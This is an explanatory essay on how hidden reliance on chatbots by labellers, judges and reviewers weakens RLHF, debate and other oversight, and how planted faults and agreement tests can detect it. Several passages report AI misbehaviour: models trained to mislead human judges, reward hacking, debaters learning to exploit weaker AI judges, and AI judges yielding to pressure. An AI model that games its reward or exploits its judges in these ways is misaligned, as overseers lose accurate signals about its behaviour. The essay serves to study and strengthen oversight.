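Suppose people choose a plain, correct answer over a polished one with a subtle mistake in 70% of comparisons, but a chatbot does so in only 40% (both figures are invented). If workers secretly pass a third of the comparisons to the chatbot, the correct answer is chosen 60% of the time overall, and its lead in the reward model's scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.41. If they pass on two thirds, the lead disappears. Beyond that, the reward model scores the polished answer higher, and training teaches the new model to produce more answers like it.

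If every choice comes from the chatbot, the reward model learns to predict the chatbot's choices. The new model then gets no correction for faults that the chatbot fails to detect. It may also look better than it is when a related model grades it later. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favour models trained on data from the judge or a related model.

### How much bad labels matter

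Human choices are noisy even when people make them unaided. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that in one popular public dataset of comparisons, the researchers and the workers they hired agreed only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the least consistent workers reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful.

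Asking workers to explain their choices doesn't prove that they made those choices themselves. Wu had 50 people choose from pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices in writing. On 200 occasions, they were shown the answer they had rejected and told it was the one they had picked. They didn't notice in 91% of these cases. One participant praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. Someone who had copied a chatbot's choice could presumably defend it just as easily.

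Wu also tested how much bad labels damage a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of comparisons before training. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap in scores between better and worse answers for a small model, and swapping 33% did so for a larger one. Developers would have had trouble noticing, because they usually check how often the reward model picks the same answer as people did, and a 10% swap lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu swapped half of the labels, choosing the top-scoring answer out of as many as 64 was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of options grew.

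Labels copied from a chatbot differ from randomly swapped ones because a chatbot will agree with people on most easy comparisons and probably differ on the close ones. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. A full swap is harsher than anything a chatbot would do, but the result suggests that a modest amount of delegation could do more damage than its share of the labels implies.

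A chatbot's choices also follow a pattern that a reward model can learn more easily than it can learn people's choices. If developers test the reward model on comparisons from the same workers, its accuracy could therefore go up as more workers delegate their comparisons to a chatbot.

### How many workers use AI

The best-known estimate of AI use by paid online workers is from June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries people had written for an older study and 320 they had generated with ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. The classifier gave 21 summaries (46%) a more than 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 (33%)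 a probability of at least 98%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Only five summaries had been typed without any pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This supports the method, but the sample is so small that the true share could be from about 20% to 61%. The figure is also now dated, and it comes from a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, found that about a third of 161 workers used AI for the same task on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers. It then tested ways to prevent this with another 720 workers. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing them the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy the text, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking them to use their "own words" made no clear difference. Of 31 workers whose behaviour strongly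 suggested AI use, only 11 admitted it. The image method is now out of date, since chatbots can read images.

The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for human ones, but they resembled each other much more. A company that only needs good summaries might be happy with them. As Veselovsky and colleagues point out, though, it could have got them more cheaply by asking a model itself, and a company that wants to know how people differ doesn't get the information it paid for.

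More recent evidence suggests that the problem has continued. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Because this figure counts researchers who noticed AI use, it is weak evidence of how many workers use AI. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which didn't prohibit it.

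These figures all concern written answers, but RLHF often needs only a choice between two answers. Choosing takes less effort than writing, so workers have less reason to have AI do it, but a click also leaves no wording that could reveal that they did. Cox's documents and interviews come closest to the real work. Projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and at least one set of instructions forbids both them and the contractors who check their work from using AI. Cox's sources are a few anonymous people, so we can't use them to estimate how often contractors use AI.

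Annotators can also avoid the work without delegating it to a chatbot. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that annotators whom nobody monitors will drift into random answers to save effort. Random choices weaken what the reward model learns from other annotators without biasing it in any particular direction, whereas choices copied from a chatbot bias it towards that chatbot's choices.

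### People who see a model's suggestions

Workers may also defer to AI suggestions that their employer openly shows them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers. The main experiment used 200 quotations from conversations about vaccines and health in New York. Five workers read each quotation and decided which of 20 themes it contained, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and others saw no suggestions.

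| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's score when the majority's labels are the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average seconds per quotation | 54 | 66–79 |

The score in the second row combines the share of GPT-4's labels that are correct and the share of correct labels that it found. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the answer key had changed to agree with them more often. The score for Llama, a model from Meta, rose slightly more when workers saw its suggestions, from 0.44 to 0.79.

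Some suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that the unaided workers had overlooked. We can't tell how often that happened, because the task is too subjective to have an independent answer key. But the change was large enough to alter what a reader would conclude about the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" went from one of the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotations when workers had no suggestions, to 19 quotations when they had them.

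These workers weren't obviously lazy. They spent longer on each quotation than workers without suggestions, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. They did no worse on simple questions testing their understanding, and they agreed with each other more, which developers normally take as a sign of good labels. All five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the page highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% when it showed no suggestions.

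The workers were not experts and GPT-4 is an old model, so the numbers may be different today. Still, anyone who used the assisted labels to judge whether GPT-4 could replace people would have greatly overrated it. Hidden delegation would distort the comparison more, because a worker who copies every label from the model always agrees with it.

### Helping people judge work that is too hard for them

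RLHF also works poorly when honest judges can't reliably assess the answers. Few people can tell which of two long proofs is correct, and a reward model trained on their guesses will score whatever looks convincing higher. Wu cites 2024 research by Wen and colleagues, which found that this kind of training can teach models to mislead people.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several, including AI-written critiques, recursive reward modelling and debate. All of these use AI to help a person judge, so they depend on how that person uses the help.

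With AI-written critiques, a model points out problems in an answer, and a person decides which of them are real. The method assumes that recognizing a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. That seems right for a program, where a critic can name an input that makes it crash, but less so for an essay that the critic calls unoriginal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also invented problems, so the person's judgement mattered. If a reviewer asks a similar model whether a criticism is fair, that model may repeat the critic's mistake.

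What an AI assistant shows people also affects how they rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), people checked facts in AI output with an AI assistant's help. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

Jain and colleagues also found that combining people's ratings with an AI's, based on how confident the AI was, worked better than using either alone. In a later test on more varied tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the combination was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly between them could have added no more than 8.9 points, and people who copy the AI's answers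 would get all of those items wrong.

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people first train AI assistants on tasks they can judge for themselves. They then use those assistants to help judge a harder task, train a new model on those judgements, and use it to help judge something harder still. To assess a plan for a bridge, for example, a person might have one assistant check the load calculations and another check the costs.

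A person has to judge at every stage, first alone and later with help from trained assistants. The argument depends on good assistants keeping each new task within what that person can judge, and on small errors not building up from one stage to the next. Delegating judgements to AI would therefore be especially harmful in the early stages. If workers copied a chatbot's choices while training the first assistants, even careful judges at later stages would rely on advice shaped by that chatbot, and they could not easily find out.

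Developers can also train a strong model on labels from a weaker judge, hoping that it learns the intended task instead of copying the judge's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite 2024 work by Burns and colleagues in which labels from weak models brought out the abilities of stronger ones. The weak models stood in for the people who would supply the labels in real use.

This assumes that the strong model can learn from the supervisor's labels without copying the supervisor's mistakes. That may be easy when the mistakes are a person's, because the strong model wouldn't make them itself. If the person secretly gets labels from another strong model, there will probably be fewer mistakes, but the model being trained is more likely to share the ones that remain, and then nothing in what it already knows would correct them.

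Specialists can help test a model even if they can't answer the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which only mark a particular answer as wrong. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI's answer is wrong, the specialist has a one in three chance of ruling it out. So if specialists rule out 10% of the AI's answers, about 30% are wrong.

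This estimate fails if the specialists consult the AI they are testing. An AI that always gives the same answer would never rule out its own choice, so the share ruled out would be zero and the AI would appear to be right every time.

### Debate and what it asks of the judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the model that won. In the original proposal, the judge is a person who makes only one decision, at the end of the debate.

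The main claim is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one model says a 10,000-line program is safe and another says it isn't. The second points to a line, the first explains why that line is harmless, and the second attacks the explanation. After a few turns, the dispute may depend on one small fact that the judge can check. If both models argue as well as possible, the honest one should win.

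Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical version of debate. A judge with limited time who reads one side's argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions come with a proof that can be checked quickly. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as which player will win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

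Later theory has tried to allow for the fact that real debaters aren't ideal. One version, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, requires only a reasonable amount of computation from the honest debater and gives the dishonest one no advantage for having vastly more. Another addresses arguments so tangled that a judge can't find the flaw. All these versions still need a judge who gets the last small step right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

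A judge who secretly passes the decision to a model like the debaters is likely to make systematic errors that the debaters share. If that model is wrong about something, the honest debater may not notice the error, and even a debater who points it out has to convince a model that makes the same error. Repeated training would then reward the debaters for exploiting whatever persuades that kind of model.

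The debate could still be useful, because models often recognize a mistake after someone shows it to them. But it could establish at most what such a model would believe after hearing both sides, while the argument for human oversight depends on the answer being one that an informed person would accept.

### Tests with human and AI judges

Early experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges reach the right answer in this setting. The benefit shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so part of it may have come from hearing quotations from the text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues used AI models weaker than the debaters as judges. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone. Both studies used models that are now far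 out of date.

Carro and colleagues had people and newer models judge the same debates. They wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three turns. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single model, which was equally likely to argue for the true claim or the false one. The researchers split the 507 human judges across five conditions and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

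| Judge | What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One advocate | 51% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One advocate | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

People's gain from debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the debate group happened to start well below the other one. After the sessions the two groups were only 9 points apart, which could be chance with roughly 100 people in each. A single judge's verdict raises the chance that the chosen claim is true only from 50%, the same as a coin toss, to 58%.

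Taking the judges' confidence into account improved accuracy. In a sample that included people from another condition, judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65% of the time.

The judges came from Prolific, so some may have asked a chatbot. A chatbot that is right about these claims 85% of the time would account for the whole gain from 41% to 58% if about 37% of the judges consulted it after reading the debate. That is fairly close to the share of Prolific workers who used AI to summarize abstracts. However, the people who faced a single advocate could also have used a chatbot and didn't improve, which is good evidence against this explanation.

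The AI judges behaved differently. GPT-5.2 improved, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse (though this could be chance), and the small Gemma model ended up doing no better than guessing. The first two started at around 85% accuracy, presumably because they already knew many of the answers, so we can't learn much from them about people who don't. Carro and colleagues tried to fix this by instructing models to hold a mistaken general belief, though following such an instruction is probably not much like actually being mistaken. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it.

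Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge, using programming and logic problems whose solutions they could check by computer. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, a second copy of that model criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

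In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic, often just summarizing the critic's opinion. Some people similarly stop watching gauges that a machine also monitors.

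Debate failed when the critic had no advantage over the judge, so these results suggest it may also fail when a judge hands the decision to the debaters' own model. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. A judge from the same family as the debaters can still benefit if it is clearly weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 16 points when it judged Opus 4.6, which could solve about twice as many of the problems.

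Their study also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. They didn't test whether further rounds would help during training.

Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper gave the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Carro and colleagues also describe a study in which debate training made models better at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them.

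### What an AI judge can tell us about people

AI judges let researchers run far more tests. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 AI judgements alongside their 507 human ones. Researchers have reason to worry about a method that repeatedly fails with a judge that knows less than the debaters, and a method that works with such a judge might work for people too. But an AI judge doesn't get tired or have a queue of other work, and it can't show whether a person would bother to read the debate.

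Using AI stand-ins for human judges can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how well people would do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate and were right 70.1% of the time. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, so anyone who tested only the AI judges would have overestimated people's accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people improved, but someone who tested only Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that debate doesn't help.

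AI judges are the right subjects to study if the people in charge will delegate anyway. On these topics, delegating would have made the verdicts more accurate, since Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time after a debate and people were right 58% of the time. Claude would have done better still without the debate. But developers want debate for questions that the judge can't already answer, and Claude's initial advantage would not help with those.

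Voudouris and colleagues suggest using a diverse jury to make a judge's systematic errors harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues' results give this some support. When panels of seven AI judges drawn from five models discussed their verdicts, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from discussion, and forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. All these judges were told to hold particular beliefs, so the figures may not apply to ordinary use. But a jury of seven people who all consult the same chatbot would be more like the copies than the mixed panel, even if the people had different backgrounds.

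### Training openly on AI feedback

Some developers openly use AI models to make some of the judgements that people would otherwise make. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticize and revise its answers and to choose between pairs of answers. A reward model then learns from those choices. Other projects combine human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes giving AI judges nearly the same written guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight examples of labelled comparisons.

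There is a strong case for having a model choose the better answer instead of human contractors. Developers know which model made each choice and what instructions it had, and they can run it again if they doubt the result. Outsiders can debate the principles it was given. The labels are cheap, and nobody has to trust thousands of bored contractors to follow a rule that is hard to enforce. Since people often disagree about which answer is better, a good model's choices may well be closer to what most people want than one hurried worker's.

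*Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* similarly argues for letting online workers use AI, because bans are probably futile and workers who obey them could fall behind those who don't. It expects people to move from labelling to auditing labels that AI has produced. But in an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's labels accepted most of them. The article itself warns of a "vicious loop" in which AI trains AI, making labels less varied and existing biases stronger with each round.

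AI labels can also change under pressure. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, and nine of them almost always corrected this. In a separate test, Wu described their choices correctly but pushed them to change their minds, and the typical model did so 91% of the time. A labelling system wouldn't normally put this kind of pressure on its AI judge, but an answer written to win the judge's approval might include it.

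How much human checking is still needed depends on what the labels are for. If a computer can test whether a program works, a person's opinion of it adds little. If the question is whether a reply would comfort someone who has just lost a parent, people's reactions are the standard, and a model can only predict them. People also have to decide what principles a model should apply. A model can judge whether an answer follows a rule as written, but people are needed to notice when the rule produces something they never wanted.

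Developers also need some human labels to find out how well the AI labels match people's views. Labellers should make these choices before they see the AI's, and secretly copying from an AI does the most damage here. Suppose an AI agrees with people on 80% of comparisons, and a company checks this on 1,000 comparisons it believes people labelled. If workers copied 300 of those labels from the same AI, the company will measure 86% agreement and think the AI differs from people on 14% of comparisons instead of 20%. If it then uses the AI to label a million more, it will be too confident in all of them because of the 300 copied answers. Much of what a company saves on routine labels would be well spent on a small group of people with enough pay and time to label these comparisons themselves.

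## How to test whether a sign-off still carries information

Anyone who relies on sign-offs needs to know whether the check catches faults, whether a person did it, and whether that person's verdict adds anything to the AI's. Each question needs its own test, because a check can catch many faults even if no person did it, and a person can do the check without adding anything to the AI's verdict. A company that pays people to label comparisons themselves, for example, has to find out both whether they do and whether their labels are worth the money.

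### Planting known faults

A manager can measure reviewers' catch rate by planting faults among the real items, counting how many the reviewers stop, and removing the rest before they do damage. Suppose a team plants 40 faults and its reviewers stop 12. The catch rate is 30%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The team can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss more than half of such faults, but it couldn't tell a 30% catch rate from a 40% one. It would need more than 300 faults to narrow the interval to five points either way.

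Programmers already test their automated tests this way. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a developer who didn't trust a test just because it passed, so she recreated failures to see whether the tests caught them.

Reviewers' confidence can't replace a test of the sign-off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that had no visible signs. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

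The test also needs items without mistakes, so that the team can measure false alarms. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested four AI models on texts with inserted mistakes. The models caught between 89% and 100% of the mistakes, but differed substantially in how often they flagged clean texts.

Some of the planted faults should be omissions. In the same study, GPT-4o caught 89% of inserted mistakes but only 45% of omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information from the paper.

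### What airports have learned

Airports have long used seeded faults to test X-ray screeners. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was one of the added images.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million false threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with real prohibited items. A screener whose score on the false images was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners did better on the false images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of the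 items, so someone who spots 90% of false images will probably miss more than 10% of real threats.

It took roughly 100 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. In half a year, a screener would have needed an average of 214 images to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The required number of images grew as screeners improved and their scores bunched together near the top. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any screener saw.

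A code reviewer would need years to see that many planted faults. Someone who reviews 20 changes a week, with a fault planted in 3% of them, sees about 30 a year. A team could therefore measure its reviewers as a group, but would rarely have enough data to justify punishing any one of them.

Somebody also has to collect the results. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that individual airports had not submitted all their data on false images, which limited the data's use for training.

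Planted faults can also be too easy to spot. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners thought about a third of the false images looked unrealistic. When AI has already filtered the work, the remaining faults may be especially hard for people to spot too. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that face recognition software made fewer false matches at its strictest setting, but people detected those at less than half the rate they did at looser settings. Planted faults should therefore be as hard to spot as the ones the AI misses.

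AI companies have less evidence of this kind than airports do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes tests that used planted failures to see what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. According to the report, nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

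Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all the activity of a company's AI agents and measuring the share that gets past both monitors and people. This would measure how well monitors and people work together, but not how carefully people read. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50, so people might never see most of the planted flaws. To test the reviewers, the company would have to plant flaws among those 50. If it planted flaws in 4% of them, the top of the usual range at airports, reviewers would see two a week, and testing them on 40 flaws would take 20 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in practice, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

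### When a model takes the test

A reviewer who secretly delegates to an AI can do very well on planted faults. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts that contained at most one wrong financial figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. Even if the AI caught only 71% of faults, as Litvak's best system did, a group of reviewers who delegated everything would stop about 28 of the 40 planted faults, compared with 12 for the people who read the work themselves.

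Medical laboratories in the United States face a similar temptation. Outside programmes check their accuracy by sending them samples whose results the laboratories don't know. Wadsworth Center, part of New York State's health department, tells laboratories to treat these samples like patients' specimens, except that they must never send them to another laboratory, even if they routinely send patients' specimens out for confirmation. According to a hospital staff guide, UCDH's *PT Survey Referral and Communication*, a laboratory that intentionally sends out a test sample loses its licence for at least a year. The federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires any laboratory that receives such a sample from another to report it.

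Because of the exception, the test measures the laboratory's own skill, which may differ from the accuracy patients get when a second laboratory confirms their results. A team that tests its reviewers has to make the same choice. It can forbid AI during the test to learn what people can do unaided, though they may not normally work that way. If it lets them work as usual, it learns how many faults the process stops, but not who or what stopped them.

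A better test for a second reviewer is to plant only faults that the team's AI has already passed. Reviewers who copy that AI's verdict will catch none of them. If the reviewers catch 12 of 40, they catch about 30% of the faults the AI misses, provided the planted faults resemble the real ones. A reviewer who quietly used a different model could also score well, but the second check would still add information, even though it came from a machine.

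### Finding out who did the check

Planted faults can't reliably show whether a person did the work. Four other methods try to, and they fail in different ways.

| Method | What it misses | Whom it can wrongly accuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden markers | Reviewers who took a model's verdict but wrote their own text; approvals without text | Almost nobody, if the marker phrases are random |
| Text detectors | The same | People who had a model polish their own review; people writing in a second language |
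| Reading-time records | Delegated checks that take as long as reading would | People who read the work elsewhere or already knew it well |
| Disclosure rules | Anyone who doesn't admit to delegating | Nobody directly, but readers may distrust people who disclose harmless help |

ICML relied on hidden markers when it punished reviewers, but markers and text detectors don't work when the sign-off is only a click. Reading-time records can help there, mainly when the time is extremely short. Two seconds on a 1,000-line change is strong evidence that the approver didn't read it on that page, but 40 minutes is only weak evidence that they did.

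Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that text detectors test for the wrong thing. Most conferences' rules allow a reviewer to write a full assessment and have a model correct the English, but forbid pasting a confidential paper into a public chatbot, even if the reviewer then writes every word of the review. A detector is more likely to flag the reviewer who had the English corrected than the one who shared the confidential paper.

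One objection to detectors is that violations are rare, so even a good detector would flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of other reviews. If 5% of 1,000 reviews break the rule, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags about 48. But violations may not be rare. If 26% of the reviews broke the rule, about the share of reviewers who seem to have broken ICML's no-AI policy, the detector would correctly flag 208 and wrongly flag 37. Most accusations would then be right, but the 37 wrong ones would still harm innocent reviewers.

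Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia sensibly suggest that a conference decide, before it sees any cases, how many false accusations it will tolerate. They would also replace "AI detected" with a statement that an accused reviewer could dispute, such as a 38% probability of forbidden AI drafting, plus a note on how well the method works for reviews of that length.

What people disclose depends on what the rules require. ICLR's 2026 rule covered any use of a language model, while NeurIPS exempted routine editing, so someone who used a model only for routine editing and didn't disclose it broke ICLR's rule but not NeurIPS's. Disclosure also depends on honesty, and most of the suspected AI users in the study of online workers described earlier didn't admit to using AI. Disclosure is still worth requiring because it takes little effort and helps readers interpret the reviews of people who answer truthfully.

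### Whether the verdict adds anything to the AI's

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a test that needs neither text nor an answer key. They designed it for online workers who label data, but it can apply to any group of people who give verdicts on the same items. For simple verdicts such as approve or block, it works like this:

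1. Have an AI model judge the same items.
2. Sort the items by the AI's answer, so that one group holds everything it approved and another holds everything it blocked.
3. Within each group, work out how often two reviewers give the same verdict on the same item. Subtract how often one reviewer's verdict on an item matches the other's verdict on a different item from that group.
4. Average the results, giving each group weight according to its size.

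The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit, since two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. Sorting by the AI's answer removes agreement that comes from copying it. In symbols, where z is the AI's answer, the score is

sum over z of P(z) × [P(agree on the same item, given z) − P(agree on different items, given z)]

Suppose an AI approves 80 of 100 changes and blocks 20. Two reviewers copy all its verdicts, so they agree with each other on every change. Two other reviewers read the changes, and both block the 20 the AI blocked. Each also blocks 10 of the 80 it approved, and 8 of those 10 are the same for both reviewers.

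| | Two copiers | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 100 changes | 100% | 96% |
| Same change, among the 80 the AI approved | 100% | 95% |
| Different changes, among the same 80 | 100% | 78% |
| Final score | 0 | about 0.14 |

The copiers score zero because, once we know the AI's verdict, one copier's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. They look better than the readers on simple agreement, but the readers keep objecting to the same changes, which suggests that both have noticed something the AI missed. The readers' score is about 0.14, which is the 17-point difference between 95% and 78%, multiplied by 80%. The 20 changes that everyone blocked add nothing to the score.

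The test measures how much information a sign-off adds, not how much effort went into it, so a score of zero doesn't prove that anyone copied. Two careful people who read everything and agreed with the AI every time would also score zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove two main results about when the method works. The stronger one covers any way of mixing one's own judgement with an AI's. It assumes that the organiser's AI answers explain nearly all of the connection between copied answers and the truth, and between one copier's answers and another's. That assumption generally failed in their data. Even separate sets of answers from the same model remained related after accounting for a third set.

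The other result covers only simple cheating, in which people copy or guess on some or all of the items. It requires that, once we know the AI's answer, careful people's answers are more closely related to each other than copied answers are to each other or to careful ones. This condition generally held when the organiser used the same model as the cheaters, but it wasn't guaranteed with a different model. If the organiser doesn't know which model people use, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each person against several likely models and keeping the lowest score.

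The researchers tested the method on two sets of human labels, one marking social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other comparing pairs of AI answers. They treated the original workers as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common answer. A useless test would rank a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater half of the time. On the comparisons of AI answers, the new method did so about 85% of the time, while none of the four alternatives exceeded 70%. On the three kinds of comment label, it did so 85% to 94% of the time, only one or two percentage points better than the best alternative.

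The new method had a large advantage in only one of four tasks, although it was the most consistent when the mix of cheaters varied. Some original workers scored below the average cheater, so a low score wouldn't justify dismissing anyone. The five models in the study are old, and real people who copy from AI may behave differently from simulated ones.

Using this on sign-offs would take some planning. Workers labelled an average of 73 items in one data set and about 180 in the other, and several people labelled each item. If a project assigns one reviewer to each change, the team would have to give a sample of changes to two reviewers who don't confer.

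Zhang and colleagues' method also assumes that human judgement is the standard. If two reviewers both dislike an unfamiliar but harmless style of programming, they will keep blocking the same changes and score well without finding any faults. A team that can find out which changes were faulty should use that information instead, or use planted faults that the AI has passed. The method is more useful for preference labels and peer review, where often nobody can say what the right answer was.

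### Remedies

Asking reviewers to commit to a verdict before they see the AI's should reduce deference. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents that enforces this order and then shows the two assessments side by side. The paper demonstrates the tool but doesn't test whether the order makes people's verdicts more independent. The best evidence is the medical research described earlier, in which people deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. Having separate verdicts also lets the team check later which was right when the reviewer and the AI disagreed. But reviewers can still consult another model before they commit.

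Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people justify important decisions in their own words. Writing a justification may prompt some reviewers to think harder, but Wu's experiment suggests that the justification is weak evidence of independent judgement.

More evidence supports asking for fewer approvals, though all of it is indirect. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a long series of requests. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It dropped by only 2% at first, then declined faster. The EU lets screeners watch X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes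 over a session. Buser and colleagues cite research finding that people are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Removing routine requests would therefore spare reviewers' attention and make faults less rare among the requests that remain.

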